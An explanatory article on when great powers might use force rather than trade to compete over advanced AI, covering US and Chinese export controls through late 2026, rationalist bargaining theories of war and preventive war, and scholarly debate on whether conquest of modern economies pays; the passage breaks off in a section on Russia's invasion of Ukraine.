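# When great powers would compete for advanced AI by force rather than trade

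## What does it mean to compete over AI by force?

States and companies compete to build, own and control the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Nearly all of this competition is economic. Governments subsidise chip factories, recruit foreign engineers, approve power stations for data centres (buildings full of the computers that run AI systems) and restrict what their firms may sell abroad. A state competes by force when it threatens, damages or seizes a rival's AI industry.

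Suppose one country has ten large data centres and its rival has eight. If the first country builds six more, it has twice as many as the rival. It can reach the same two-to-one lead by disabling three of the rival's eight with a cyberattack on the cooling systems, explosives at a substation or missiles. But building leaves twenty-four working data centres in total, while disabling leaves fifteen and gives the rival a reason to hit back. A state that cares mainly about how much AI it has will prefer to build, but sabotage becomes more attractive the more the state cares about how much it has compared with the rival.

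### Terms

A great power is a state that could put up a real fight against the world's strongest country. The political scientist John Mearsheimer used roughly that test in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), and added that in the nuclear age a great power also needs nuclear weapons that would survive an enemy's attack. The United States, China and Russia are the usual candidates. China has more than 600 warheads and the other two are believed to have more than 5,000 each, according to *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* in The New Indian Express. Writing on AI rivalry deals mostly with the United States and China.

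Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, though the term has no official definition. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection published by the research organisation RAND, leaves the definition to each contributor. Most of the definitions include human-level performance or better at tasks that matter, a general rather than narrow scope, and some autonomy. Superintelligence is AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or field mice. "Advanced AI" covers all AI at or beyond today's frontier, including AGI and superintelligence.

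Compute and model weights matter most to anyone who thinks of attacking or stealing AI. Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips in data centres, that developers need to train and run AI. Model weights are the file of learned numbers that makes up a trained model. A thief who copies the file has the model but still needs compute to run it.

### Brute force, coercion and deterrence

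In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished two ways of using military power. Brute force takes or destroys something directly, whether or not the other side agrees. Coercion uses threats or limited harm to make the other side do what one wants. Because the other side must decide to comply, it has to know what is demanded and believe that the harm will stop if it gives in.

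A state can use the same weapon for brute force or coercion. It uses brute force if it bombs a rival's chip plant to eliminate it. It uses coercion if it damages one building and threatens to hit the others unless the rival halts a training run. The rival then has a reason to comply because it can still save the remaining buildings. An anonymous saboteur can still wreck a machine by brute force, but a rival cannot comply with an anonymous threat that carries no clear demand.

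Deterrence is coercion that aims to prevent an action. A state can deter by denial, making the action look unlikely to succeed, or by punishment, making it look likely to bring more harm than gain. In his chapter of the RAND collection, Karl Mueller applies both to attacks on AGI projects. A government can harden or hide its facilities (denial) or threaten retaliation (punishment). Mueller adds a further approach, reassurance, in which the government offers transparency or a share of the technology to give rivals less reason to attack.

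### From investment to invasion

The instruments of competition over AI run from the purely economic to the openly military.

| Instrument | What the state does | What happens to the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | Builds data centres and power plants, hires researchers | Keeps everything it has |
| Subsidy | Pays domestic firms to build what the market alone would not | May lose customers |
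| Export control | Forbids sales of chips, machinery or minerals to the rival | Loses a supplier |
| Espionage | Copies model weights, chip designs or training methods | Keeps its own copy but loses exclusive possession |
| Covert sabotage | Corrupts software or damages equipment and hides its role | Loses time and equipment, perhaps without knowing why |
| Blockade | Stops ships or aircraft that carry chips, fuel or machinery | Loses trade with third countries too |
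| Strike | Hits data centres, factories or power supplies | Loses the facilities |
| Invasion | Occupies the territory where the industry stands | Loses facilities, people and land |

Force in the ordinary sense begins with sabotage. Espionage is hard to classify. A spy who copies model weights takes something without consent, which technically meets Schelling's definition of brute force. But the spy breaks nothing, and governments have long spied on one another without going to war over it. A blockade, by contrast, is an act of war under the traditional law of nations even if nobody fires a shot.

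Countries can also compete militarily without using force. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, uses other RAND researchers' list of five AI "races" between nations: to develop AGI, to adopt AI across the economy, to lead the world market in AI, to put AI to military and intelligence use, and to avoid a race to the bottom on safety. A country could win all five, including the military one, without attacking anybody.

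### Export controls, the border case

A government that imposes an export control tries to weaken a rival without seizing or damaging anything the rival owns. The United States and China both now rely on such controls, and each accuses the other of abusing them.

In October 2022, Washington began requiring licences for sales of advanced AI chips to China, and a year later it widened the controls. The stated aim was to restrict Beijing's ability to buy and make high-end chips critical for military advantage, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, added certain high-bandwidth memory to the controls. This is the fast memory that feeds data to AI chips.

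The policy then loosened. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, and in January 2026 the Bureau replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review. *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, from Financial Express, lists the conditions, which were partly about security and partly about commerce. Independent US laboratories had to test the chips, and shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity that went to American customers. Chips that entered the United States on their way to China also faced a 25% tariff.

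On 16 November 2026 Washington tightened its chip export controls again to stop Chinese companies from renting abroad the chips they could not buy. The new rule requires exporters to get a licence to ship advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China. The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip throughput, summed across linked data centres. The Bureau also required licences for shipments to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, where it suspects traders divert chips to China.

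A day later Nvidia announced that it was no longer shipping even licensed chips to China, and did not explain why. Beijing also restricts H200 imports to encourage the use of domestic processors, and by then about 600,000 of the chips were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland.

China's controls cover materials. In December 2024 it banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, which semiconductor and weapons manufacturers need. Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that the ban was widely seen as retaliation for new American chip restrictions. In April 2025 Beijing put controls on seven rare earths, metals used in products from smartphones to defence equipment, and in October it extended those controls. China has about 70% of the world's rare earth refining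 capacity, according to Exame's *China dá mais dois meses de trégua aos EUA* (2026), so other countries cannot quickly switch supplier.

Much of this is on hold. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in South Korea in late October 2025, China suspended the October measures and the December 2024 ban for a year. In November 2026 it extended the two suspensions by two months, to 10 and 27 January 2027. Its general licensing requirements and its ban on exports to American military users still apply.

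A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman called the American rule "typical economic coercion" the day after its release, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The Bureau says it wants the world to adopt American technology for legitimate business while it keeps sensitive computing away from uses that threaten national security, according to NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole*. China defends its mineral controls in much the same terms. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade academy, told the state-run Global Times that they safeguard national security and help to prevent instability (*China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals*, 2026).

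Schelling's test gives the two governments' controls different labels from the ones the governments use. A control is coercive if the government imposing it wants something from the target and would lift the control in return. China's mineral controls now fit that description fairly well, since Beijing renews the suspensions for weeks at a time while it bargains over tariffs. The American chip controls fit it less well, because their stated purpose is to keep certain chips out of Chinese hands, and no Chinese concession on another subject would achieve that. Their logic resembles that of brute force, though without the violence. The H200 licences of January 2026, with their quota and tariff, look more like ordinary trade policy.

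Of the export controls, the November rule comes closest to the use of force. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can apply to chips already installed in a foreign data centre if the owner later starts renting large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. Regulating what third parties do with hardware they already own goes further than refusing to sell it, and is somewhat closer to a blockade. But the government has not destroyed or seized anything, and a company that breaks the rule faces legal penalties rather than military force. Export controls are therefore still a form of economic competition, though a borderline one.

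### Three aims of force

A state that turned to force over AI could want one of three things.

A great power could use force to seize AI capability, such as model weights, chips, a chip factory or the engineers who know how to run it. Seizure benefits the attacker only if what it takes survives the attack and the attacker can make it work.

A state could want to deny AI capability to a rival. (In "deterrence by denial", the word instead refers to denying an enemy a successful attack.) The attacker can achieve this aim through destruction alone, without gaining any AI itself. A missile strike for this purpose destroys what a state trying to seize AI would want to capture.

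A great power could also use a lead in AI against others, to gain territory, win political concessions or disarm a rival. The extreme case is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let one actor dominate all others. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes a milder case in which, by 2030, AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster. By 2040 the field would have advanced as far as it otherwise would in a century, and navies might be able to find the missile submarines whose value as a deterrent depends on staying hidden. Whether any AI could do this is disputed. James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed to the RAND collection, expects countermeasures such as decoys to defeat such sensing.

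Coercion can serve any of these aims. For example, a state can demand that a rival hand over a model, stop training one, or give up a province. The aims also reinforce one another, because a government that expects a rival to use a future AI lead against it has a motive to deny the rival that lead now. Mueller stresses that leaders' beliefs are what matter here. Even if a disarming first strike is technically out of reach, fear that a rival is about to become capable of one could lead a government to attack.

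### The United States and China in late 2026

The United States leads in AI, but there is no agreed measure of its lead. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count, and that existing tests of what AI systems can do are imprecise. The result also depends on what one compares.

American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic lead in AI models. According to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, many saw Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot launched in July 2026, as a major step towards closing the gap.

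The gap is easier to see in hardware. Pruet and colleagues roughly estimate that the United States has more than five million AI chips. The H200, the best-known chip that Nvidia had licences to sell to China, is two generations behind the company's newest line, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Chinese companies have partly made up the difference by renting remote access to chips. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that such access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claims that four Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, built their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Washington has never cleared for sale to China. If he is right, the gap in models is narrow partly because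 Chinese developers still have access to American hardware, and the November rule could widen it.

American officials now talk about superintelligence as a matter of national power. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Trump declared in September 2026 that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Even the November chip rule, a technical document about licences, includes the term "Super Intelligence semiconductors".

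AI laboratories have their own reasons to study this subject. Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior figures in national security and concluded that AI could alter deterrence, the resources that national power depends on, and governments' ability to understand what their rivals are doing. They also ask whether compute will become a decisive resource for nations. OpenAI uses a lot of compute, so it has a commercial stake in that question. None of the people they interviewed felt able to predict what would happen. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, told them that decision-makers are torn between claims that AI will end the human race and claims that it cannot add four-digit numbers.

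The evidence for a race is weaker on the Chinese side. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, but worry that American policy could provoke it to. When Xi met Trump in Shenzhen in November 2026, he described US-China relations as "generally stable and improved".

On the public record, no great power has attacked another over AI. That record could be incomplete, because a state that sabotages a data centre or corrupts a training run has good reason to make the damage look like an accident. Mueller argues that a large missile strike on an AGI project would be obvious, but that many other attacks, such as cyberattacks, sabotage and assassination, could stay hidden.

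## Why do states fight when a deal would cost less?

No great power has openly attacked another over AI, and the standard theory of war offers a reason. War destroys lives, money and equipment. If two governments can foresee roughly how a war would end, they can agree on that result in advance and keep what the fighting would have destroyed. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, concluded that a full explanation of a war must show why the two sides missed a deal that both would have preferred, as well as showing that a government stood to gain from fighting.

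### The bargaining range

Fearon's model has two states, A and B, that disagree over how to divide a prize worth 1, such as a disputed territory. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability p, and otherwise B wins it. War costs A an amount cA and B an amount cB, whoever wins. On average, war is therefore worth p − cA to A and 1 − p − cB to B.

A does better in peace if its share is larger than p − cA. B does better in peace if its share is larger than 1 − p − cB, meaning A's share is below p + cB. So both do better with any split that gives A between p − cA and p + cB than with war. This bargaining range is cA + cB wide, which is the combined cost of the war.

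Suppose two states, A and B, can divide $100 peacefully, or each pay $20 to fight for a 50% chance of winning all of it. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each, so both prefer any split from $31/$69 to $69/$31. If A's chance of winning were 70%, both would prefer any deal that gave A between $50 and $90. A stronger state gets a better deal, but both sides still do better by making a deal than by fighting.

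The model assumes that the states do not enjoy gambling. Fearon thinks few leaders have enjoyed it, with Hitler as a possible exception. The costs of war in the model are relative to the value of the prize. A government that believes superintelligence will decide the fate of nations may see even a terrible war as a small loss by comparison, which narrows the range of deals that both sides prefer to war.

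### Private information and bluffing

Two states can fail to reach a deal if they disagree about who would win. If both players in the $100 game feel certain of victory, each expects $80 from fighting, and no split gives both of them $80. Fearon argues that fully rational governments could disagree in this way only if each knew something the other did not. They could then share what they knew and find a deal, unless one of them had a reason to lie.

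States usually have a reason to exaggerate their strength or their willingness to fight, because doing so may win them a better deal. Their rivals therefore discount whatever they announce.

A can then find it rational to risk war. Suppose that A has an even chance of winning and a war cost of 0.1, and that B's cost is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.4. (The numbers in this and later examples are illustrative.) If A demands 0.6 of the prize, B always accepts. If A demands 0.9, B accepts when its cost is high and fights when its cost is low. A then gets 0.9 half the time and a war worth 0.4 the other half, an average of 0.65, so the larger demand is better for A despite a 50% risk of war.

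Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost sure they would win. The Japanese chief of staff gave his side a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved, but it could not use this knowledge to win concessions. The Russians had no reason to believe boasts about Japanese troops, and explaining the war plan would have spoiled it. A state can make its claims more believable by doing something costly, such as mobilising troops, but such steps can raise the risk of war.

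AI makes this problem worse because its military value is hard to observe. Goldstein points out in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that there is no obvious way to turn a test score into a chance of victory. Goldstein is writing about war between AI systems and people, but two governments comparing their AI-equipped forces have the same difficulty. They may also face Japan's dilemma. A government whose AI can break into a rival's military networks could prove it with a demonstration, but the rival would then know which vulnerabilities to fix.

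Private information does not explain every war. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, notes that long civil wars continue for years after each side has learned what the other can do. He also doubts that uncertainty explains why Britain fought Germany in 1939. Britain was unsure of Hitler's aims for most of the 1930s and made concessions. It chose to fight as it became more certain of his aims, because it would not give him a free hand in the east.

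### Indivisible prizes

Some prizes seem impossible to share. Only one prince can hold a throne, and if AI gave one state the power to dominate all others, two rivals could not both have that power.

Fearon accepts that a prize that can't be divided could cause a war, but doubts that this happens often. States can pay each other, as the United States did for Louisiana and Alaska, or trade one issue for another. They can also draw lots, as Mafia families have done to allocate construction contracts. When leaders cannot compromise, the obstacle is more often domestic politics than the prize itself.

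Powell argues that two states disputing an indivisible prize could hold a lottery that gives each the same chance of winning it as a war would, without the losses of fighting. But the loser of the lottery could refuse to hand over the prize and fight anyway. Powell therefore classes indivisibility as a commitment problem, a situation in which a deal fails because one side cannot credibly promise to keep it later.

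### Commitment problems and preventive war

No world government enforces agreements between states. This matters most when one state is gaining power, because it can demand better terms later, whatever it promises today. Its rival may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

Let the prize pay out 1 in every period, and let both states value a payoff in the next period at δ times the same payoff now, where δ is less than 1. A wins a war with probability p1 if it happens now and with a higher probability, p2, if it happens later. A makes the offers, and B can accept or fight. The winner of a war keeps the whole prize from then on, and war costs B an amount c per period. (Fearon charges the cost once instead, which changes the algebra slightly but not the logic.)

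An income of 1 per period is worth 1/(1 − δ) today. If B fights now, it can therefore expect

(1 − p1 − c) / (1 − δ).

If B waits, A will become stronger and will offer B only what war would then be worth to it, 1 − p2 − c per period. The most A can do now is to give B the entire prize in the first period. The best peace that B can get is therefore worth

1 + δ(1 − p2 − c) / (1 − δ).

B fights if war is worth more than this peace. Multiplying both expressions by 1 − δ and cancelling terms gives the condition for a preventive war:

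δp2 − p1 > (1 − δ)c.

The condition applies only while B's later share, 1 − p2 − c, is above zero. If the formula gives a negative number, B's share is zero, because A cannot take more than the whole prize.

Suppose that δ is 0.9 and A's current chance of winning is 0.5. The table shows B's choice for three combinations of A's later chance of winning and B's cost of war.

| A's later chance (p2) | B's cost per period (c) | War now is worth | Best peace is worth | B's choice |
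|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 4.0 | 1.9 | Fight |
| 0.55 | 0.1 | 4.0 | 4.15 | Accept peace |
| 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.5 | At least 1 | Accept peace |

In the top row, A can give B everything in the first period, but B then gets only 0.1 in each later period. In the middle row, the shift in power is small enough for A to compensate B. In the bottom row, B expects to get nothing after the first period, but war would leave B with so little that one good period is worth more.

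B attacks because it expects to have to accept a bad peace once A is stronger. This can happen even if B does not fear an invasion and judges A's motives correctly, since a well-meaning A would still have reason to use its improved position.

German leaders worried about Russia's growing military power in 1914. A stronger Russia might never have attacked Germany, but it could have pushed harder in the Balkans and destabilised Germany's ally Austria-Hungary. A Russian promise to hold back would have been worth little once Russia had become stronger. This fear made German leaders more willing to risk a war, but Fearon does not think it caused the First World War by itself, since they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

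### How large must the shift be?

In the example, B fights if A's chance of winning will rise above about 57%. The threshold is low because A makes the offers and so keeps everything the two states save by avoiding war. If B made the offers and war also cost A 0.1 per period, B would keep those savings and would fight only if A's chance were going to rise above about 77%.

Powell derives a general rule from cases like this. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more than the bargaining surplus, which is the amount the two sides would save by not fighting. He shows that the same rule covers two other commitment problems from Fearon's article.

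One reason states fight is that attacking first can bring a large advantage. Suppose state A wins with probability 0.65 if it strikes first but only 0.4 if state B does, and each loses the equivalent of 0.1 of the prize by fighting. A will hold back only if peace gives it at least 0.55 of the prize, and B only if it gets at least 0.5. Those shares add up to more than the whole prize, so no split satisfies both. Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage has often been large enough to cause a war without other causes, but a smaller one still narrows the range of deals both sides would accept.

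States can also end up fighting when they are bargaining over something that is itself a source of power. In 1939 Stalin wanted some small islands from Finland to help defend Leningrad. The Finns refused partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the Soviet Union invaded. Fearon later showed that such bargaining need not end in war if the states can trade in small steps that each change the balance of power only slightly. War is a risk when a single concession would cause a sudden jump in power.

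Powell also describes a reason for war that doesn't depend on a shift in power. Deterring a rival costs money every year, and a war that removed the rival would end the expense. If the two sides' military spending takes a larger share of their resources than a war would destroy, at least one of them may prefer to fight. In 1953, President Eisenhower wrote that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely could drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship.

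### Could AI create a commitment problem?

In the model, the speed of AI progress affects whether states fight. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that if AI improves military power gradually, rivals can develop their own systems and roughly keep up. A state that expects a sudden, decisive jump has more reason to attack before it happens. Goldstein adds that a fast shift leaves the declining state less time to rearm, find allies or reach a settlement.

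Nobody knows whether AI will shift military power this quickly. A new model can score far higher on tests than its predecessor, but armed forces still have to build it into weapons and train people to use them. If that takes years, power may shift slowly even when the software improves quickly. But a government that expects a rapid shift has the same motive for preventive war whether or not its expectation is correct, though how likely it would be to act on that motive is disputed.

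A state about to take a large lead in AI could try to reassure its rivals. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how the United States might promise not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival, and identify two obstacles. A promise restrains a government only if it would lose more than it gained by breaking the promise. A damaged reputation, or the loss of a sum of money that seems huge today, might matter little to a country that AI had made far richer and stronger. The government's intentions could also change if new leaders took office or the current ones became more ambitious as their power grew.

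Patell and Guest think that rivals would be hardest to reassure if everyone were certain that the United States was about to gain such power. In practice, rivals would probably doubt whether AI could provide it, whether the United States would get it first, and whether the United States would use its advantage to destroy them. They might also expect to catch up. Even an imperfect promise could then make waiting look better than war. Uncertainty could therefore help to prevent a war here, although uncertainty about strength can also cause wars, as in 1904.

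Fearon mentions that a rising state can also avoid an attack by transferring some of its new power to its rival, as European states sometimes did when they let others gain territory to match their own. Unlike land, an AI model can be copied and shared, but the copy alone would not restore the balance if the rival lacked the compute to run it. Each transfer would also have to be large enough to reassure the rival without giving it a lead.

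### What if leaders do not calculate for the whole country?

The model treats a state as one rational decision-maker, but governments are made up of people who have different interests and make mistakes. A leader might misjudge how much harm a war would do, or might benefit from victory while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm.

Fearon agrees that both happen, but argues that one cannot tell how much irrationality or domestic politics contributes to war without first knowing what rational states would do. Comparing real leaders with rational ones led him to doubt part of his own account. If private information about military strength mattered greatly, a rival's refusal to back down should make leaders think the rival was stronger than they had assumed, but he knew of no clear case of this in diplomatic records. Leaders may more often disagree about strength because they reason differently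 from the same facts, which could easily happen with AI.

Powell responds by adding domestic politics to the model. Suppose the faction in power keeps 90% of the country's resources but would get only 10% if it lost power. It has a 50% chance of staying in power after a peaceful settlement and a 90% chance after a victory. The country has a 60% chance of winning a war, and fighting would destroy 10% of the prize. The country as a whole would prefer any deal that gave it more than 54% of the prize to war, and the rival would concede up to 64%. But the ruling faction would do better in a war unless the deal gave the country about 89%. It therefore fights, even though both countries would have been better off with a deal. The opposition could prevent this by promising the faction a larger share after a peaceful settlement, but it would have no reason to keep that promise once it held power.

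*War Is in the Error Term* makes a different objection, that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining a particular war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. Fearon concedes that bluffing and unenforceable promises are always present in international politics, so by themselves they cannot explain why one crisis leads to war and another does not. But the size of a power shift and the cost of fighting do vary, and the model can show when they make war more likely, even if it cannot predict which crisis will end in war.

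## When does conquest pay?

A state that could gain a lot by fighting can also demand a lot in a peaceful deal, so the potential gains from conquest affect bargaining as well as war. Conquerors once took land, crops and slaves, which kept most of their value under a new owner. Scholars have argued for more than a century about whether a conqueror can still profit from taking a modern economy.

### Returns to force

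The returns to force are what a state gains from using force, net of its costs, compared with spending the same resources peacefully. Force pays if

p·s·V − L > (1 + r)C.

V is the target's value and p is the chance that the attack succeeds. The conqueror can extract only a share, s, of that value because fighting destroys things, people resist, and governing takes soldiers and officials. L is the cost of sanctions and lost trade. C is what the state spends on the attack, and r is the return those resources would have earned at home over the same period. The right-hand side is what the state would have had if it had stayed at peace.

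In a hypothetical example, a state has a 70% chance of capturing a target worth 100. The attack would cost 20, which the state could instead invest at home for a 10% return. Attacking would also lose it 5 in trade. If the state could extract half of the target's value, conquest would bring in 0.7 × 0.5 × 100 − 5 = 30 on average. Investing at home would leave it with 1.1 × 20 = 22, so conquest would pay. If it could extract only a fifth, conquest would bring in 9, and investing at home would be better.

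With these numbers, the state breaks even if it can extract about 39% of the target's value. But even a state that could extract half of that value would do better to stay at peace if domestic investment earned more than 50%.

The inequality includes only wealth, so it leaves out deaths, a leader's ambitions, and any security a state gains by weakening a rival. It also compares war with leaving the target alone, whereas Fearon compared war with a deal.

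### Angell and the futility of conquest

In *The Great Illusion* (1910), the British journalist Norman Angell argued that conquest no longer paid, because industrial wealth depended on credit and trade, which a looting army would destroy. If German soldiers emptied the Bank of England, he reasoned, the panic would spread to German banks, and German businesses would lose more than the soldiers had taken. If Germany annexed territory and left property alone, the owners would keep their wealth and ordinary Germans would be no richer. In his account, a conqueror therefore faced either a large L from looting or a small s from leaving property alone.

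Angell claimed that a war between industrial countries would not pay, but governments could still start one. The outbreak of the First World War four years later is therefore compatible with his claim, although people have often cited it against him.

Later scholars added that nationalism had made occupation unprofitable. Workers would strike, sabotage machinery or work slowly, and the occupier would spend more on suppressing them than it could extract.

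### What Germany took from occupied Europe

Liberman's *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) challenged the quagmire view with five cases: the German occupations of western Europe in the two world wars, the occupation of Germany's Ruhr and Rhineland in 1923–24, the Japanese empire, and the Soviet Union's control of Eastern Europe. He concluded that an occupier could exploit an industrial society if it was ruthless enough. He blamed a lack of ruthlessness for the two episodes that paid poorly, the occupation of Belgium in the First World War and the first phase of the Ruhr occupation.

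Liberman even thought that modernisation had made conquest more profitable. He reasoned that richer countries have more to take, that people who do not grow their own food must keep working under occupation or starve, and that the technology that helps dissidents communicate also helps the police watch them.

Occupied France shows how much a conqueror could extract. It paid Germany 479 billion francs between 1940 and 1944, and in 1943 the payments equalled 55.5% of French output, according to research by Filippo Occhino, Kim Oosterlinck and Eugene White summarised in The Wilson Quarterly's *Currying Maximum Favor*. Germany did this with fewer than 40,000 occupation officers. French leaders expected Britain to surrender soon and wanted a good position in a German-led Europe, so they handed over more money and labour than the armistice required. *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation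 in World War II* estimates that the payments required a 16% cut in French consumption for twenty years.

Few other countries yielded as much. Early in the war, Time reported, a British minister told Parliament that five countries were paying about $4.9 billion a year to support German occupation forces, of which France paid $3.9 billion. Danchev's *Vassals can be good for you*, a sceptical review of Liberman's book, quotes Liberman's finding that West Europeans contributed far more per person to the Nazi war economy than East Europeans. Occupied Europe as a whole added 10% to 15% to the German economy in any one war year, according to estimates in *The contribution of Occupied Europe to the German wartime economy* (2019), a blog article that leaves out some annexed territories.

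Liberman's rule of thumb, which he considered conservative, was that a conquered state is worth half as much economically as a committed ally. This is much less than half of everything the country produces, because even a willing partner contributes only part of its output.

These figures cover only extraction, so they help estimate s·V but do not show whether the whole inequality holds. Liberman deliberately left out the cost of the fighting and any sanctions by other states, and he accepted that conquest is usually unprofitable once those are included. Germany, for example, extracted a great deal from France but was in ruins by the end of the war.

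### Brooks's reply

In *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, Brooks (1999) agreed that scholars had been too quick to assume occupied peoples would resist, but questioned Liberman's choice of cases. Liberman studied only places that a conqueror had already subdued and tried to exploit. Countries that fight hard against an invasion will probably also resist an occupation, and conquerors often avoid them. Germany might have found Britain much harder to exploit than France. If Brooks is right, targets with a low p tend to have a low s as well, and past successful occupations make conquest look more profitable than it would be elsewhere.

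Brooks also doubted that the Soviet empire, Liberman's only case after 1945, had been profitable. The Soviet Union took a lot from East Germany just after the war, but later paid heavily to keep its allies. A RAND study put the cost of the empire as high as 3% of Soviet national product in 1980, with almost two-thirds of it going to Eastern Europe. A 1988 report to the Soviet premier estimated subsidies to the East European allies at $17 billion a year. Liberman argued that the allies spent more than that on armed forces that served the Soviet bloc, but Brooks doubted that those forces would have been loyal in a war.

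He mainly argued that advanced economies had changed since the Second World War in ways that made them hard to exploit even if nobody resisted.

The wealth of a knowledge-based economy depends heavily on its workers. A conqueror can ship grain and machinery home, but it can move only a few key people, as the Soviet Union did with German scientists. Advanced machines are also much less useful without the people trained to run them. Some of the most skilled workers may flee, though Brooks conceded that a conqueror that struck quickly and closed the borders could stop most of them.

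New ideas need investors who will take risks, but a conqueror cannot credibly promise not to confiscate their profits. This is a commitment problem like those that cause wars, but here it makes victory less valuable. The conqueror can lend its own capital instead, but then it has less to invest at home.

Researchers are also harder to supervise than miners. A guard can see whether a miner is digging, but not whether a researcher who appears idle is avoiding work or solving a difficult problem. The conqueror has to monitor researchers more closely, which tends to reduce innovation.

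Companies had also spread production across many countries. An invader that would once have captured a whole car industry might now capture only a transmission factory, and would have to build or buy the engines, body panels and suspension to make cars. It could try to sell the transmissions to the company that used to own the factory, but that company would soon look for a safer supplier and stop upgrading the plant.

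Technology had spread in a similar way, through alliances between firms. In 1992 IBM, Siemens and Toshiba agreed to share the cost of developing a new semiconductor chip. A country that attacked one partner's laboratories might capture only part of the technology, and could damage research that its own companies relied on. Such damage adds to L in the inequality.

Companies could also buy what armies used to seize. By 1989, American firms owned a quarter of Canada's 500 largest corporations. Brooks thought this helped explain why the United States had no wish to conquer Canada, although it could have done so easily. Foreign investment raises r by making the peaceful use of resources more valuable.

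Brooks could not test most of this directly, because nobody had conquered a highly advanced economy since 1945. He claimed only that the benefits had fallen greatly, and he expected the damage to innovation to build up over time. That damage would matter less to a government that wanted a factory's output for a war next year.

### Why rich countries do not seize oilfields

Brooks's argument applies best to economies that rely on engineers and complicated supply chains. It does not explain why powerful countries leave alone weak neighbours whose wealth comes from natural resources. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, Saddam Hussein's men found that the money in Kuwait City's bank accounts had already been transferred abroad electronically, but nobody could move the oil.

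Coe and Markowitz (2021) argue in *Crude Calculations* that the profitability of conquest depends on the productivity of the potential conqueror's own economy as well as on what the target has. Soldiers and equipment cost a productive country more, because the same people and capital could have produced more in the civilian economy. But a productive country can also field a more efficient army, which needs fewer people to do the same job.

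This simplified example, which uses invented numbers and is not the paper's model, shows how the effects work against each other. Each country wants an oilfield from which it could extract $3 billion. The example assumes that victory is certain, that there are no sanctions, and that the only cost is what the soldiers would have produced at home in a year.

| Potential conqueror | Output per worker | Soldiers needed for a year | Output given up | Does conquest pay? |
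|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor country | $10,000 | 100,000 | $1 billion | Yes |
| Rich country, army twice as efficient | $100,000 | 50,000 | $5 billion | No |
| Rich country, army twenty times as efficient | $100,000 | 5,000 | $0.5 billion | Yes |

If a rich country's workers are ten times as productive as a poor country's, conquest costs the rich country more unless its army is also at least ten times as efficient. Growth makes conquest less attractive when productivity rises faster in the civilian economy than in the armed forces, and more attractive when it rises faster in the armed forces.

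Coe and Markowitz's explanation for the decline of conquest works only if the rising value of work at home outweighed the improvement in armies. It plausibly did, because an occupier still needs patrols, guards and administrators, even if better aircraft and missiles help to defeat the enemy army with fewer people. Gartzke (2023) similarly argues in *Economic Freedom, Development and Casualties in Interstate Conflict* that occupation takes a lot of labour, which becomes more expensive as a country develops, while the basic goods that occupation yields have tended to become cheaper.

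Brooks's account predicts that a conqueror will find an oilfield easier to exploit than a software industry, however rich the conqueror is. If productivity matters as Coe and Markowitz argue, two countries could expect to extract the same amount from the same oilfield and still disagree about whether to invade. Their argument also allows for conquest to return. A technology that made occupation much cheaper without making civilian work more valuable would raise the returns to force, while one that made civilian work more valuable without making occupation cheaper would lower them.

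### Russia's invasion of Ukraine

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 shows that a great power may still try to take territory from a large industrial neighbour. Whether it also shows that conquest can still be profitable depends on why Russia attacked and what it gained.

Gartzke thinks the invasion does little to undermine the link between economic development and peace. He describes Vladimir Putin's view of national greatness as backward-looking and compares it with Hitler's demand for living space in the east while Germans were leaving eastern farms for city jobs.

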